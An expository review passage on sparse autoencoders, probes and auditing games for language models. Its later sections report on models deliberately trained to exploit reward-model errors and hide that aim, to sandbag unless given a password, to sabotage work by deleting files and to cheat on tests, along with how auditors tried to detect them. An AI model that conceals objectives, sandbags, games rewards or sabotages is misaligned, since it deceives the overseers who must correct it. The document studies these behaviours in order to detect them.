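|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When people had no warning, all three explanations significantly lowered their rating of the flawed model, from 4 to 3. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, they became less sure of the model but did not reject it. Those shown influence functions were just as unsure about the sound model. The only group that clearly rejected a flawed model had both a warning and TCAV, which can test only for concepts that somebody has thought of. In separate tests, heatmaps also tended to highlight the planted cue in models that did not rely on it.

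*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. The two positions are compatible if an explanation contains a trace of the cue but people fail to notice it. For a developer, however, overlooking the trace is as serious a problem as not having one.

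Adebayo and colleagues did not test lists of components. Such lists have an advantage in principle, because a component can appear in the list without anyone naming its cue first. The toxicity case shows that this can work when the cue is a set of recognisable words. A background blur would be much harder to spot in example photographs, and heatmaps and TCAV were poor at revealing it even when the researchers knew it was there.

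People can sometimes find unsuspected faults without looking inside the model. In *Clarify* (2024), 26 non-experts used an interface to describe models' errors in ordinary language. One model classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Researchers already knew that it confused hair colour with gender, but participants also noticed that it consistently misclassified people with "dirty blonde" and "bleach blond" hair. Any tool for inspecting a model's components should have to beat this baseline when the errors are present in the developer's data.

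Inspection should have a greater advantage when the data contain no examples of the fault. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 such faults in a ResNet-50 by altering a small fraction of the training data so that each trigger would produce a particular wrong answer. A smiley emoji anywhere in the picture made the model answer "bullfrog" 96 per cent of the time, and a fork made it answer "cicada" 31 per cent of the time. Other triggers were styles applied to the whole picture, such as wood grain.

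The researchers used nine methods to generate pictures that might reveal each trigger, without access to images that contained it. They asked 1,000 people to identify the triggers from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. A hundred people saw the pictures from each method, and another hundred saw the pictures from all nine. No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time, and none worked for the style triggers. People who saw all the pictures did best, though not by a significant margin.

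Casper and colleagues compared visualising the output for the wrong class, such as "cicada", with visualising the ten units in the layer just before the output that contributed most to that class. Visualising the ten units was less helpful. The researchers suggest that several units together detect a trigger, and that most of the pictures show things unrelated to it. The more successful methods all searched for pictures that change the final answer, without identifying which units are responsible.

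The researchers may also have chosen unhelpful units. They ranked units by how much doubling each one's activation raised the class score, averaged over ordinary validation photographs. A unit that responds to a smiley emoji is hardly active on such photographs, so it would rank low even if its weight for "bullfrog" were very large. Ranking latents by error rate has the same weakness, because it can find only latents that are active on the developer's data. A sparse decision layer might do better on this test because it lets people rank units by weight and read all of them, but the experiment used only a dense layer.

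Real faults may be harder to find than these planted ones. Training usually creates an especially strong link between a planted trigger and its answer, and a developer looking for an unknown fault doesn't have eight options to choose from.

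## Removing a fault once it has been located

Developers who know that a classifier relies on a spurious cue would normally collect and train on examples that have the cue without the label or the label without the cue. Sometimes they have no such examples. If all the scans of one disease come from a single hospital, more scans from the same sources won't teach the classifier to ignore the hospital. Another option is to switch off the sparse components that represent the cue, which works at least in simple cases. But simpler methods have often worked about as well, and dense activations have usually been better for detecting a known concept when developers have labelled examples of it.

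### Switching off gender

In 2024, Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT (spurious human-interpretable feature trimming) and tested it on the professor-or-nurse classifier described earlier. All the professors in the classifier's training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

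The classifier averages Pythia-70m's activations over all the tokens of a biography and takes a weighted sum of the result. The SAEs for this model have hundreds of thousands of latents in total, too many to ablate one by one, so the researchers estimated each latent's effect:

effect of ablating a latent ≈ −activation × average slope

The slope is how much the classifier's error rises per unit of activation, averaged over ten points between zero and the actual activation. For a latent with an activation of 2 and an average slope of −0.3, ablation should raise the error by about 0.6. The researchers summed these estimates over each biography's tokens, averaged the sums across biographies, and kept the 67 latents whose effect exceeded a threshold.

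They then read each latent's dashboard and asked whether the latent was related to profession. They judged 55 irrelevant, many of which detected gendered pronouns or names, and kept those that detected subjects such as nursing and academia. They set the 55 latents to zero whenever the model ran. As an optional last step, they refitted the weighted sum on the same biased biographies. The activations now carried little information about gender, so the classifier had to use profession despite the bias in the data.

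The table gives results on the balanced data as percentages. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so 50 means no dependence on gender. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
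| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, refitted | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Concept similarities | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The original classifier mostly detected gender. After SHIFT and refitting, it was as accurate as a classifier trained on balanced data, even though no one had labelled any male nurses or female professors. The latents the researchers chose also worked at least as well as latents chosen automatically using the balanced labels.

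They could not run the same procedure with neurons because they could interpret hardly any of them. Instead, a program used the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons that contributed most to the gender bias. Even with this advantage, the neurons did much worse, because those that carried gender also helped to identify the profession. However, these neurons were the mixed entries criticised in an earlier section, so the result does not show how SHIFT would work with a model's actual units.

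Concept similarities are a stronger baseline. The researchers listed 20 words such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", measured how similar each biography's activations were to those of each word, and trained a classifier on the 20 similarities alone. This method needs no SAE and takes much less reading than SHIFT. SHIFT with refitting beat it by about ten points in Pythia-70m. In a repeat of the experiment with the larger Gemma-2-2B, the gap was five points (95.0 against 90.2 per cent), and SHIFT without refitting reached only 76.0 per cent. Ablation had removed gender but also damaged the classifier's use of profession, which refitting repaired.

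### Deleting the words instead

An even simpler baseline did almost as well as SHIFT. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* deleted pronouns and titles such as "he", "her" and "Mrs" from the biased biographies and trained an ordinary classifier on what was left. The classifier was right 93.7 per cent of the time on the balanced data, and 89.2 per cent of the time for the group on which it did worst.

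That classifier used an early layer of Pythia-70m. On the layer that Marks and colleagues used, word deletion reached only 86.5 per cent, well below SHIFT with refitting. A developer who has no balanced data can't easily tell which layer will work best, so the two methods may be less evenly matched in practice than their best scores suggest. Still, deleting a few dozen words takes minutes, while SHIFT requires trained SAEs and someone to read 67 dashboards.

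The same post tested which of the 55 latents ablated by SHIFT were needed. Ten came from the SAE at the model's input, where activations represent individual tokens with no context. Ablating only these ten gave 85.6 per cent accuracy overall and 72.3 per cent for the worst group, while ablating only the other 45 gave 84 and 58.5 per cent. Much of SHIFT's success on this task therefore came from something close to deleting words. It remains uncertain whether SHIFT would work on a cue with no characteristic words, which is where developers would need it. The post concludes that the task is too easy to be a good test, not that the method is bad.

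Unlike word deletion, SHIFT doesn't require the developer to suspect gender in advance. The experiment did not test this advantage, because the researchers had built the bias into the data themselves.

### A benchmark built on SHIFT

SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs, includes a spurious-correlation-removal task adapted from SHIFT. A classifier learns to predict a target, such as profession, from data in which the target correlates with a cue, such as gender. The test then ablates the latents identified as representing the cue and measures the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. A high score means that the SAE represents the cue and the target with separate latents, so ablating the cue's latents removes little information about the target. If one latent responded to both women and nursing, ablating it would remove information about both gender and profession.

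For Pythia-70m, training on balanced data instead of biased data raised accuracy from 61.9 to 93.0 per cent, a gain of 31.1 points. Ablating the researchers' 55 latents achieved 86 per cent of that gain, and ablating the 55 neurons achieved 44 per cent. The benchmark score depends on how well the SAE separates the concepts, but does not measure whether a person reading the latents would pick the right ones.

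*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) used the benchmark to test a change to SAE training. In ordinary training, a latent's encoder weights and decoder direction can become so different that the latent detects one thing and writes another. The new method forces their dot product to equal 1, so adding any amount of the latent's direction to the activations raises the encoder's sum by that amount.

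In Pythia-160M, the new method improved the removal score at every level of sparsity. In Gemma-2-2B, ordinary training did slightly better with up to about 110 active latents per token, and the new method did better above that, by a growing margin. The paper suggests that alignment matters more when the SAE has to be more selective, but the Gemma result suggests the opposite, since an SAE with more active latents is less selective. Developers who want to read only a few latents per token would therefore gain least. The experiment compared two ways of training an SAE, so it doesn't show that either is better than deleting words.

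Many developers also have a narrower goal than removing every trace of gender. They may want a model to understand that "Maria" is usually a woman's name without inferring that Maria is a nurse. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2026), Shan and Mueller partly separated the two in Gemma-2-9B. When they ablated latents chosen for their estimated effect on biased answers, the model relied less on stereotypes about race, gender and professions but recognised names as accurately as before.

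### Linear probes on latents and on dense activations

The profession classifier is an example of a linear probe, a small classifier that detects one concept from a model's activations. It calculates

probability of the concept = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w·x))

where x is the list of activations. Training fits the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples and leaves the model itself unchanged. A dense probe gives a weight to every activation. A probe on SAE latents can use only a few of them, and a person can look up what each one means.

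Restricting a probe to a few latents might help when data are poor. A dense probe has thousands of weights, so with 20 examples it can easily fit accidental patterns. If the concept has its own latent, the restricted probe has far fewer ways to fit such patterns.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They took the activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. They fitted each SAE probe to the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

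With enough SAEs and settings to try, some SAE probe will beat the dense probe on some task by luck. The researchers therefore compared a set of five standard methods that use dense activations with a set containing the same five plus the SAE probes. For each task, they picked the method from each set that did best on validation data, much as a developer would, then measured its AUROC on new data. This selection method does not work when the validation data are misleading, so for wrong labels and shifted data they compared one SAE probe directly with a dense probe.

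| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of using latents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | up to 1,024 training examples | slightly worse on average; chosen for 14 of 113 tasks |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no average improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 per cent positive examples | no average improvement |
| Wrong labels | up to half the labels flipped | no average improvement |
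| Shifted data | 8 tasks with altered test texts | often worse |

In the middle three conditions, the latents did not help on average at any setting, even with very few examples. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the main experiments with Llama-3.1-8B. They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, and the newer ones were not significantly better.

In one of the shifted tasks, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and then in French translations. The SAE's latent for mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it did not activate on the French phrase. A developer looking at a dashboard of English examples would not have seen this problem.

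The researchers also asked a language model to rank the latents by relevance and dropped the less relevant ones, much as a person does in SHIFT. Dropping them raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for the living-room task and 0.052 for another. These gains were small compared with the loss from the shift, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem.

An apparent success for SAEs depended on a weak baseline. Probes that use only the last token may miss evidence earlier in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, the probes beat the dense last-token methods 19.6 per cent of the time, up from 2.2 per cent. But the dense methods were still restricted to one token. Once they could also draw on the whole text, through a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent. *Takeaways From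 Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when the researchers looked hard for a better baseline.

### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in SAEs, ran a similar test on a task it cared about. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a user was asking Gemma-2-9B for something harmful. Some requests included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The team trained the probes on about 4,000 examples and tested them on about 3,900 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data.

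The dense probe was almost perfect on the familiar and the new data. No single latent could fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fitted it and did well on similar examples, but was distinctly worse on the new ones. The team had expected a probe limited to a few meaningful latents to generalize better to unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

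A dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse on the new data than one trained on the original activations. This probe could use everything the SAE had preserved, so the SAE must have discarded useful information.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because the team had used SAE latents to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, then removed those differences before training the final probes. Without that cleaning, the dense probe might have relied on the differences and done worse.

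After these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team stopped prioritising basic research on SAEs. Smith and colleagues thought the field had probably over-invested in SAEs, but still used them to explore unexplained behaviour. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader shift from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to solving specific problems with measurable results. It advises researchers to start with simple methods, such as prompting, probing or reading a model's written reasoning, and to develop more complicated ones only if those fail.

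### Whether readable latents steer better

Developers may also want to steer a model with an SAE by adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations as it generates text. The latents that are easiest to interpret may not be the best ones for steering.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured readability by how well automated labels predicted which texts would activate the latents. For steering, they used the score from AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept (C), follows the user's instruction (I) and reads fluently (F):

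steering score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so an answer that mentions cake in every sentence but ignores the question gets no credit.

SAEs with more readable latents were somewhat better for steering. The rank correlation was 0.298, so in a randomly chosen pair of these SAEs, the more readable one is also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time. The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active latents per token, and there was no clear relationship among those with several hundred.

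Many latents barely affect the output, so Wang and colleagues selected those that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering scores by 52.5 per cent on average over the best earlier selection method, but steering scores no longer correlated with readability. A developer who wants to steer a model should therefore choose latents by testing their effect on the output. However, the study compared averages for whole SAEs, so it does not show whether the clearer of two latents in the same SAE would steer better. Smith and colleagues also count AxBench's comparison of steering methods among the negative results for SAEs.

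### The argument over probing

Marks, the first author of the SHIFT paper, objected to treating the probing results as a test of SAEs. In Marks's view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. That could be false even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into readable concepts, with nothing missing. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a model's true concepts might give a probe only a slight advantage, and the DeepMind team says it is now less sure that a probe using an ideal SAE would beat a dense one.

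A DeepMind researcher replied that the team had changed course because of more than one experiment. Attempts at several other practical tasks had also failed, and the known defects of SAEs were accumulating. A score slightly below the dense probe's would have been acceptable, but such a large gap suggested that the SAE had not found the right concepts.

Marks's objection is convincing for the probes restricted to a few latents, but it doesn't explain why the dense probe on the rebuilt activations did worse, since that probe had no such restriction. The dense probe's result is evidence against the SAEs themselves, at least for this concept.

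Another participant in the discussion questioned the task because people decided which requests counted as harmful, and the model's refusals may depend on a slightly different concept. A dense probe can learn the human definition directly, while an accurate SAE would have a latent for the model's concept and score lower because of the difference. A better test would be to predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse after reading part of a request. The dense probe is still the better tool for someone who needs to filter out requests that people consider harmful.

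### Discovering concepts and acting on them

These results suggest using SAEs to propose concepts that nobody had thought to look for, and dense methods to detect or change a concept once someone has named it and collected examples. SAEs are less suited to the second task because they may have no latent for the concept a developer needs, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* showed with artificial data.

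The DeepMind team found that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless examples included questions and the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could do well by using punctuation. The team doubts it would have noticed this from a dense probe alone.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A latent that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They also found this without an SAE, by running the dense probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and seeing that it was most active on punctuation. The SAE still has two advantages. Public tools already provide labels for many latents, and an SAE can list several separate cues where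 a dense probe blends them into one direction.

Choosing a dense method for acting on a known concept also requires some care. One contributor to the discussion with Marks reported that the direction a linear probe learns classifies well but can't be used to steer or ablate the concept. Subtracting the average activations of one class from those of the other, which needs only labelled examples, gave a direction that worked for both purposes.

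SHIFT does not fit neatly into this division, because it acts on a known cue without labelled examples that separate the cue from the target. Marks expects most of the value of interpretability to come from such cases, and only about 35 per cent from discovering unexpected problems. One of Marks's examples is a model that might be giving either the answer it believes or the answer it thinks the person believes. If the two coincide throughout the training data, a probe trained on that data can't tell them apart. Another commenter doubted that this would happen often, since developers could put their effort into creating the missing data instead of into interpretability.

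The sceptic is right about gender, because deleting a short list of words was enough. Marks concedes that this makes it less certain that SHIFT will work on harder problems. The post on word deletion proposes more relevant tests, such as using SHIFT to reduce the bias towards flattery in a reward model, which scores answers during training. When the post appeared, its author knew of no one who had tried this.

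## Auditing a language model for hidden behaviour

If SAEs are best at proposing concepts that nobody had thought to look for, they should be useful for auditing. An auditor must find out whether anything is wrong with a language model that seems to behave well, without knowing what to look for. With an ordinary model, nobody knows the right answer, so nobody can tell whether an audit succeeded. Researchers therefore hold auditing games, in which a red team trains a model with a known defect and one or more blue teams look for it. The fastest team to win the best-known game relied on SAEs, but simpler tools have since done as well or better in most comparisons.

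### A model trained to please its grader

That game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), whose first author also led the work on SHIFT. The defect concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. Reward models make mistakes that a chatbot can learn to exploit.

The red team invented 52 such mistakes, including that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, whatever the dish, and Python code with a naming style that Python programmers avoid. The red team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that presented these mistakes as the findings of a fictional Oxford study, then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five, and new ones that it had only read about in a prompt. The red team concluded that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward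 models, not just 47 separate habits. They also trained it not to admit this aim when questioned.

Anyone who chatted with the model for long enough would notice odd habits, so the blue teams had to explain them. Their test case was the model's habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To win, a team had to trace this habit to the supposed mistakes of reward models and identify more than 90 per cent of those 52 mistakes.

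Three teams received the model's weights and its training data, including 4.5 million sequences of general text. One in 10,000 of these, or about 450, came from the fictional documents. The organisers asked one of the three teams not to use SAEs. A fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model knew about the fictional mistakes, after which listing the mistakes was easy.

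| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | A latent | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | Odd behaviours, then a latent | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, data, no SAEs | Revealing prompts, then a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and answers only | Nothing | over 14 | over 70 |

The sharpest contrast in the table is between Teams 3 and 4, and it comes from the training data rather than SAEs. Team 3 never used its access to the weights, so the data was its only practical advantage over Team 4. Team 3's prompts got the model to mention reward models and an Oxford study, and a search for those words would have led straight to the relevant documents. The team had in fact found them moments earlier by searching for a fictional name that the documents reused. Team 4 identified less than 15 per cent of the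 behaviours. It noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, but without the data it couldn't rule out that someone had trained in each habit directly.

### Almost 200 latents for one sentence

The researcher on Team 1 knew only that the instructions mentioned "potentially concerning" behaviours. They gave the model sentences on that theme and checked which latents activated. The second sentence they tried was "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors."

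The researcher chose to examine the latents active on the full stop, in order of activation. After almost 200, they reached one whose strongest examples were documents about the mistakes of reward models. These were the documents the red team had hidden, and they appeared as examples because the blue teams had trained their SAEs on the game's own data.

Reading almost 200 latents in 90 minutes leaves less than half a minute for each. That is too little for the careful checks described earlier, but it was enough here because the documents were so strange that they could be recognised at a glance. Marks and colleagues say the researcher would have found the latent much sooner by choosing the word "behaviors". After the game, they trained an SAE with a million latents. In that SAE, a latent for reward-model mistakes ranked sixth on one token of the same sentence, and 37th when they summed each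 latent's activations over the whole sentence. Summing is safer for someone who doesn't know which token matters.

Team 2 used latents less directly. The team chatted with the model, listed its odd habits, and found a latent that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film. The team then used latents with similar decoder directions to find a few training conversations in which the red team had accidentally left traces of its method. These helped the team write better prompts, which brought out more odd habits. Finally, the team put a list of the habits into one prompt, and the eighth most active latent was about reward-model mistakes.

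### Searching the data instead

Marks and colleagues at first took Team 1's success to mean that the SAE had uncovered information that the model contained but would not output. They later found that semantic search could have produced the same result. Semantic search uses a small separate model to turn the query and each document into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. It then returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's. When the researchers used Team 1's sentence as the query, one of the fictional documents ranked 20th in the results.

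So an auditor could have read 20 documents instead of almost 200 latents, without needing an SAE. The interpretation of the latent is also weaker, because semantic search doesn't use the audited model and so can't reveal what that model knows. The latent, too, may have just been responding to text about the behaviour of AI systems.

However, latents also worked in cases where semantic search failed. An auditor may have only an example of the behaviour, such as a recipe with unwanted chocolate. Semantic search usually missed the connection to a document about reward models because the two texts have little in common, but the relevant latents were active on such examples. In an example of another of the 52 habits, the model said that wedding rings contain gold and added gold's atomic number. A latent for reward-model mistakes ranked 18th over that whole exchange.

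The auditor doesn't need an example of the hidden behaviour. A special marker precedes each of a chatbot's turns. In 100 ordinary conversations, 83 latents were active on this marker more than 90 per cent of the time, and two of them concerned reward-model mistakes. At Team 1's pace, an auditor could review all 83 in under an hour.

These cases are better evidence for SAEs than the game, because the latents connected a behaviour to training documents that hardly resembled it. But Marks and colleagues already knew the answer, and they thought to check the marker only after noticing that one of these latents was often active there. They also ranked latents by how strongly steering them affected an odd habit. This found the right latents only when they changed the activations by an unusually large amount, and raising some of those latents made the habit less likely, so an auditor who found them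 could easily have misjudged what they do.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later trained Llama 3.3 70B to have the same defect and conceal it better, so that kinds of prompts that had exposed the original model no longer worked. They then applied a public SAE that was made for the ordinary Llama and had not been trained on the fictional documents. Among the 20 latents most active on the marker, one was active exactly where the model showed its odd behaviours, and also on those documents. But in the ordinary Llama, the same latent responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, with some machine learning, so an auditor judging it by its usual examples might well have skipped it. The researchers did not run a blind auditing game, so they don't know whether the latent would have helped anyone.

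### Why four teams are too few

Measured in researcher-hours, Team 1 was almost seven times as fast as the team without SAEs, while Team 2 took three times as long as that team. Either difference could be due to the people, since the teams differed in size, background and how much time each member spent.

The organisers had planned a single team with SAEs. One of its members, working from New York, found the documents on the first morning, before most of the Californian members were awake. The organisers then moved this researcher and anyone who had seen the solution into a separate team, Team 1, and the others carried on as Team 2. Team 1's time of 1.5 hours is therefore that of the fastest person in a larger group, chosen after the fact. A fairer comparison is that the original SAE team took 1.5 hours and Team 3 took 6, but that is a single race, and its result depended on the second sentence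 that one person happened to try. The table probably also leaves out the work of training the SAEs, which the teams could do before the game.

The training documents explicitly described the model's hidden behaviour, which also made the game easier for every team that had the data. A real defect may come from thousands of training examples, none of which mentions it. Keyword search and semantic search would then find little, and the examples that activate a latent most strongly would be much harder to interpret. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this, and think the explicit documents may also have made it easier for the SAEs to learn the relevant latents. They conclude that interpretability can in principle help with audits, but that more blind games are needed to show that it does in practice.

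### An AI agent as the auditor

People can't play the same auditing game twice, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. Some versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from documents that described it. The team then trained every version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger form of this training.

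The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most settings it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name up to ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if any of them was right. In each setting, the researchers ran it 16 times on each model, for a total of 896 runs.

| Extra tool | Success |
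|---|---|
| None, chat only | 35.5% |
| Three special ways of prompting, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with another model writing many varied prompts | 51.6%, 53.2%, 58.0% |
| Reports from an automated behaviour tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed only the model's outputs. For the SAE tool, the researchers ran the model on 50 general prompts, took the 50 most active latents at each token, and kept only the tokens where the latents shared a theme. Reading the labels of these latents gave the agent little benefit on any type of model.

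The effect of internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing it, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On models with stronger training of this kind, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The 2025 model had also learned its secret from documents, so it was probably among the easier kinds to audit with latents.

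SAEs did make a clear difference for one model, which expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The SAE labels included AI governance and criticism of government systems, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias became obvious. Luck alone would produce such a large difference in fewer than 1 in 100 comparisons. AuditBench has 56 models, so one such case might still be luck, but the labels were so closely related to the behaviour that they probably did help. Other tools worked better on this model. Two of the tools that generate many prompts each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, succeeded in 14, and they are an internal tool like SAEs.

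### When the auditor misses the evidence

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by asking a language model whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the known test cases. The SAE tool produced a label about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the model cheated on tests. The clue is easy to recognise for someone who already suspects cheating, but the agent had to think of that possibility itself.

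A tool can also distract the agent. When the agent read reports from the automated tester, it questioned the model only about a third as often, and many of its questions followed up suspicions in the reports that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Steering models towards honesty produced confessions to faults they did not have. In other cases, the agent gave up on a good tool early, often trying it only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat, according to Sheshadri and colleagues' announcement of the benchmark. Team 1's researcher, by contrast, read through almost 200 mostly irrelevant latents.

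This is a serious weakness especially for SAEs, because they output a long list of labels, most of which are accurate but irrelevant. Testing only whether the right latent is on the list will overrate the tool. The generated prompts probably did better because they elicited the behaviour itself, which takes less interpretation. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

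### Faults that nobody planted

A stronger agent did not close the gap in a study of behaviours that had arisen on their own. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of unexpected answers from ordinary language models and looked for their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that picks a random number, evidently because of the names of the code's two parameters. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts when they were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

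The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Opus had either the conversation alone or the conversation and one of three internal tools. The SAE tool let it choose up to 32 tokens at a time and read the labels of the 15 most active latents on each. None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings. The tools changed some answers, but made them worse about as often as they made them better.

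Karvonen and colleagues have a convincing explanation for why the same kinds of tools do better in auditing games. A planted behaviour often shows up as an active concept that is unrelated to the prompt. For example, it is suspicious if a latent for AI regulation is active while the model answers a general question. But the cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, which the auditor can already read. When code contains "max" and "min", the auditor learns nothing new from latents about ranges. The auditor needs to know that the names caused the error, and a list of active latents doesn't show that.

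The test excluded ablation and steering, because changing the model's activations comes close to running the experiment whose result Opus was supposed to predict. The tools might therefore be more useful to a developer who can intervene. But that developer can also edit the prompt and run the model again, and a complete investigation of this kind by an AI agent cost one or two dollars. Internal tools are more useful when no edit to the prompt would settle the question, such as whether a model gave a good answer only because it had recognised a test.

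### Sandbagging and sabotage

The UK's AI Security Institute ran an auditing game on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The red team trained these two to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. It also gave some models harmless oddities, such as using double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

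After 160 hours, the blue team was right about one model in five, having missed one sandbagger and accused all three innocent models. A linear probe for deception had flagged the sandbagger that the team missed, but the oddities also set off false alarms, and the team found the probe's results hard to trust. In a second phase, the team could also train the models, and it was right about two in five. Training a sandbagger on a single worked example from a test restored its full performance on that test. But the same training sometimes improved innocent models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

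The blue team never used SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, researchers who knew which models were sandbagging applied a public SAE to them. Some of the most active latents had labels about programming errors, hedging and refusals, which seems to suggest sandbagging. But on the ordinary Llama, which was not sandbagging, the most active latent during the tests was about refusing unethical requests, although the tests involved no refusals. A blue team could easily have accused that model too. Taylor and colleagues remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped. The institute's summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, is more favourable. It calls internal methods significantly more promising than methods that use only outputs, and describes both probes and SAEs as useful but fragile. The game supports this for probes, at least on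 one model, but all the evidence for SAEs comes from researchers who already knew which models were sandbagging.

Auditors can sometimes detect a saboteur without internal tools when the model makes little effort to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic audit of five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had been trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting files, and two were harmless. An automated tester held about 2,100 conversations with the models. A researcher then had two hours to study the results and classified all five correctly.

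The tester's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The tester therefore had purely behavioural evidence that it failed to carry into its conclusions. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Treutlein and colleagues expect subtle sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch.

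### Comparing two models from the inside

Auditors often have a second model to compare with the one they are auditing, such as its predecessor. If they could read only the latents that differ, the list would be much shorter. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE built for this purpose. It reads the activations of two models on the same text, computes a single list of latents, and rebuilds both sets of activations from that list. Each latent therefore has two decoder directions, one for each model. If the direction for model A has length a and the one for model B has length b, the latent's share in A is

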